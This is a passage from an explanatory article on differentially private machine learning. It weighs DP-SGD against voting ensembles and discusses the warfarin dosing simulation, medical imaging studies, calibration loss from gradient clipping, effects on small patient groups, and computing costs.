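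The second test used a 20-layer neural network on CIFAR-10. Only DP-SGD and voting apply to such a network. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, DP-SGD overtook a vote among 16 networks after about five answers, but both were far less accurate than the unprotected network, which labelled 86.6% of new photographs correctly. Even at $\varepsilon=5$, the better private method fell at least 30% short of that accuracy.

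Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that voting did poorly partly because their privacy accounting treated every vote as close. They also measured only label accuracy, so their ranking may not hold for a service that returns probabilities.

Private training has improved a great deal since 2020. Zhu and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ of 72.3%, or 94.7% with the help of public images. Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, and *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) names Google and Meta among the companies that have used DP-SGD in their services. Privacy accounting for voting has also improved, so the crossover points of 80 and 5 answers describe the methods of 2020.

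### The warfarin simulation

Accuracy figures don't show what an error does to a patient. A warfarin dose that is too low can put a patient at risk of a stroke, and one that is too high can cause uncontrolled bleeding. After using a warfarin-dosing model to infer patients' genotypes, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated how preventing this attack would affect patients' health.

The researchers simulated a clinical trial, drawing patients from the 853 they had kept out of the training data. Each simulated patient started on the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, a dose set by the ordinary genetic model, or a dose set by a differentially private version of that model. A physiological model predicted how the patient's blood would respond over 90 days, while a standard protocol adjusted the dose at each clinic visit. The researchers used the predicted clotting times to calculate the risks of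 stroke, bleeding and death.

At $\varepsilon\le1$, the attack inferred genotypes no better for patients in the training data than for others, and it beat guessing by only about 5 points. But for every $\varepsilon$ up to 5, dosing with the private model carried a higher risk of death or other serious harm than the fixed dose, up to 1.26 times as high. The fixed dose uses no genetic data and so leaks nothing. At $\varepsilon\ge20$, the private model seemed to improve on the fixed dose for stroke and death, but the attack also worked nearly as well as on the unprotected model, so no setting gave both safety and privacy.

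This study tested private training by adding noise to the training objective, so it gives little direct evidence about adding noise to each answer. Its method also used far more noise than necessary. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015), which included two of the original researchers, repeated the work with the same data and simulation but added noise to the parameters of a regularised regression. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the resulting doses were almost as accurate as the unprotected model's, and the modelled risks of stroke, bleeding and death were much lower than with the earlier method.

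At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the new method reduced the model's mean squared error from 22.57 to 1.82, but the attack's accuracy on VKORC1 rose from 35% to 45%. An accuracy of 35% is no better than guessing, so the old method had defeated the attack by making the model useless. When Wu and colleagues kept the method fixed and used more training data, the error also fell and the attack's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%.

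They argue that this will happen with any better mechanism, because an accurate dosing model has to learn the link between gene and dose that the attack uses. Because their doses were accurate, the original simulation is weak evidence that differential privacy must harm patients.

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) examines the part of the risk that noise can reduce. The attacker knows everyone else's records and tries to identify the real model among three candidates, one for each VKORC1 variant the patient might have. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parameters limited this inference and kept the dosing error satisfactory.

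### Later medical studies

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025, most of which used DP-SGD. The table gives some of the studies' results. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Looser budget | Tighter budget |
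|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% ($\varepsilon=7.9$) | 84.0% ($\varepsilon=0.5$) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% ($\varepsilon=8$) | 92.0% ($\varepsilon=0.5$) |
| Brain MRI scans | accuracy | 90.1% | 90% ($\varepsilon=10$) | 81.6% ($\varepsilon=1$) |
| Speech disorders | accuracy | 99.1% | 95% ($\varepsilon=7.5$) | 88.3% ($\varepsilon=0.9$) |
| Skin photographs | accuracy | 69.1% | 61% ($\varepsilon=10$) | 43% ($\varepsilon=3$) |

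Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models can stay clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10, especially for images, and they call budgets between 5 and 10 strong protection. That label is generous, because the budgets at which these neural networks kept their accuracy give only a weak formal guarantee, although they may still stop the attacks that researchers have tried. Small linear models such as the warfarin regression don't have this problem.

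Pretraining on other data helped consistently, and some networks trained privately from scratch learned nothing useful. In one study of chest X-rays from several institutions, accuracy on patients from other hospitals hardly changed between $\varepsilon=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$. The studies in the review's comparison of budgets report measures like accuracy and AUC rather than a modelled risk to patients like the one in the warfarin trial.

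### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk of returning to hospital should return. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, then average the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across the groups.

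Private training tends to worsen calibration, and noise is only part of the reason. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports poor calibration across a wide range of image and language tasks and identifies gradient clipping, the step in DP-SGD that limits each record's influence on the model, as a major cause.

Capping each patient's influence on training can make a model understate risk even without any noise. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, 10 of them returned to hospital, and a model learns a single risk $p$ for all of them. Each patient who returned pulls $p$ up with strength $1-p$, and each of the others pulls it down with strength $p$. Training settles where the pulls balance, at $10(1-p)=90p$, which gives the correct 10%. If every pull is capped at 0.5, the ten patients who returned can pull with a total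 strength of only 5. The balance is then at $90p=5$, and the model predicts 5.6%. The clinic's regression avoids this error because it shortens the patients' records before training and never caps their pulls.

Zhang and colleagues propose rescaling the logits after training. Temperature scaling divides them all by one number, and Platt scaling also shifts them. The service has to choose these numbers from data, so it chooses them privately as well. Across seven tasks, rescaling cut calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average and lowered accuracy by at most about a percentage point. A single adjustment for everybody can still leave scores too high or too low for particular groups of patients.

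More recent work also finds that calibration worsens as the noise increases. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports results for DP-SGD on handwritten digits at three privacy budgets. The calibration error was 3.4% at the lowest accuracy (94.0%) and 2.3% at the highest (97.5%). A new way of choosing the cap lowered these errors to 3.0% and 2.0%. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) notes that hardly anybody has studied calibration when several organisations train a model together privately, which is how hospitals often collaborate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds that private training makes language models invent more facts, and points to miscalibration as one mechanism.

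### Small groups

In the 100-patient example, the cap reduced the influence of the ten patients whose outcome was unusual. It can do the same to a minority whose illness follows a different course. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) examines training methods that lower the cap as training goes on. If the cap in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the reported risk would fall from 5.6% to 1.1%. The paper sets a minimum for the cap, which significantly raised accuracy for the worst-served class.

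*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives three sources of unequal error in a simple neural network: the cap, differences in how strongly each group's features stand out from the noise, and each group's share of the data. A group's error from privacy shrinks as its share of the data grows.

The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined private training with methods designed to treat groups equally, and privileged subgroups lost the most accuracy. For some subgroups the models learned almost nothing. The fairness methods may have caused part of the loss, since its size depended on which method the researchers used. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies, only five of which examined fairness between groups. In one, private training hurt the classification of speech disorders more for some age groups than for others.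 In another, on medical images, the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was and did not correlate with group size. Some under-represented groups did better with more privacy.

Voting can fail a small group before the service adds any noise. Suppose 50 of the clinic's 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and the clinic splits its records at random among 100 models. About 60 of the models will have no patient with the condition in their training data. Those 60 can outvote the others on every question about it, and the vote will look decisive. Adding noise to the logits of a single model doesn't cause this problem, because that model is trained on all 50 patients.

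### Computing

Adding noise to a logit takes one random number per answer, but a vote takes more computation because every model has to process every query. Van der Maaten and Hannun's service ran 16 networks for each photograph, or 256 linear models for each digit, and the PAC privacy service for CIFAR-10 ran 128 networks. For the clinic's small regression, the extra computation is negligible. For a large network, a vote can multiply the computation per answer a hundredfold, unless the owner uses the private answers to train a single replacement model.

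The computation needed for training rises less steeply, since each voting model is trained on only its own share of the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training the 16 networks took as much computation as 500 passes through the full dataset, while DP-SGD made 100 passes. DP-SGD also has to compute and cap a separate gradient for every record, which takes extra computation.

Choosing settings such as the strength of the regulariser uses up data as well as computing time. Wu and colleagues tested 24 combinations of settings. To keep the choice private, they trained each candidate on a different group of patients and held back one more group to compare them. They could therefore train each candidate on only a twenty-fifth of the warfarin data, about 100 patients. At small values of epsilon, a setting they had calculated from theory, without looking at the data, gave better doses than the one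 this search picked.

Some of the limits on use that reviewers recommend are unnecessary. Mohammadi and colleagues advise hospitals to limit each user's queries to a privately trained model because, they say, every query uses up privacy budget. But in their theoretical section they classify such queries as post-processing, which uses none.
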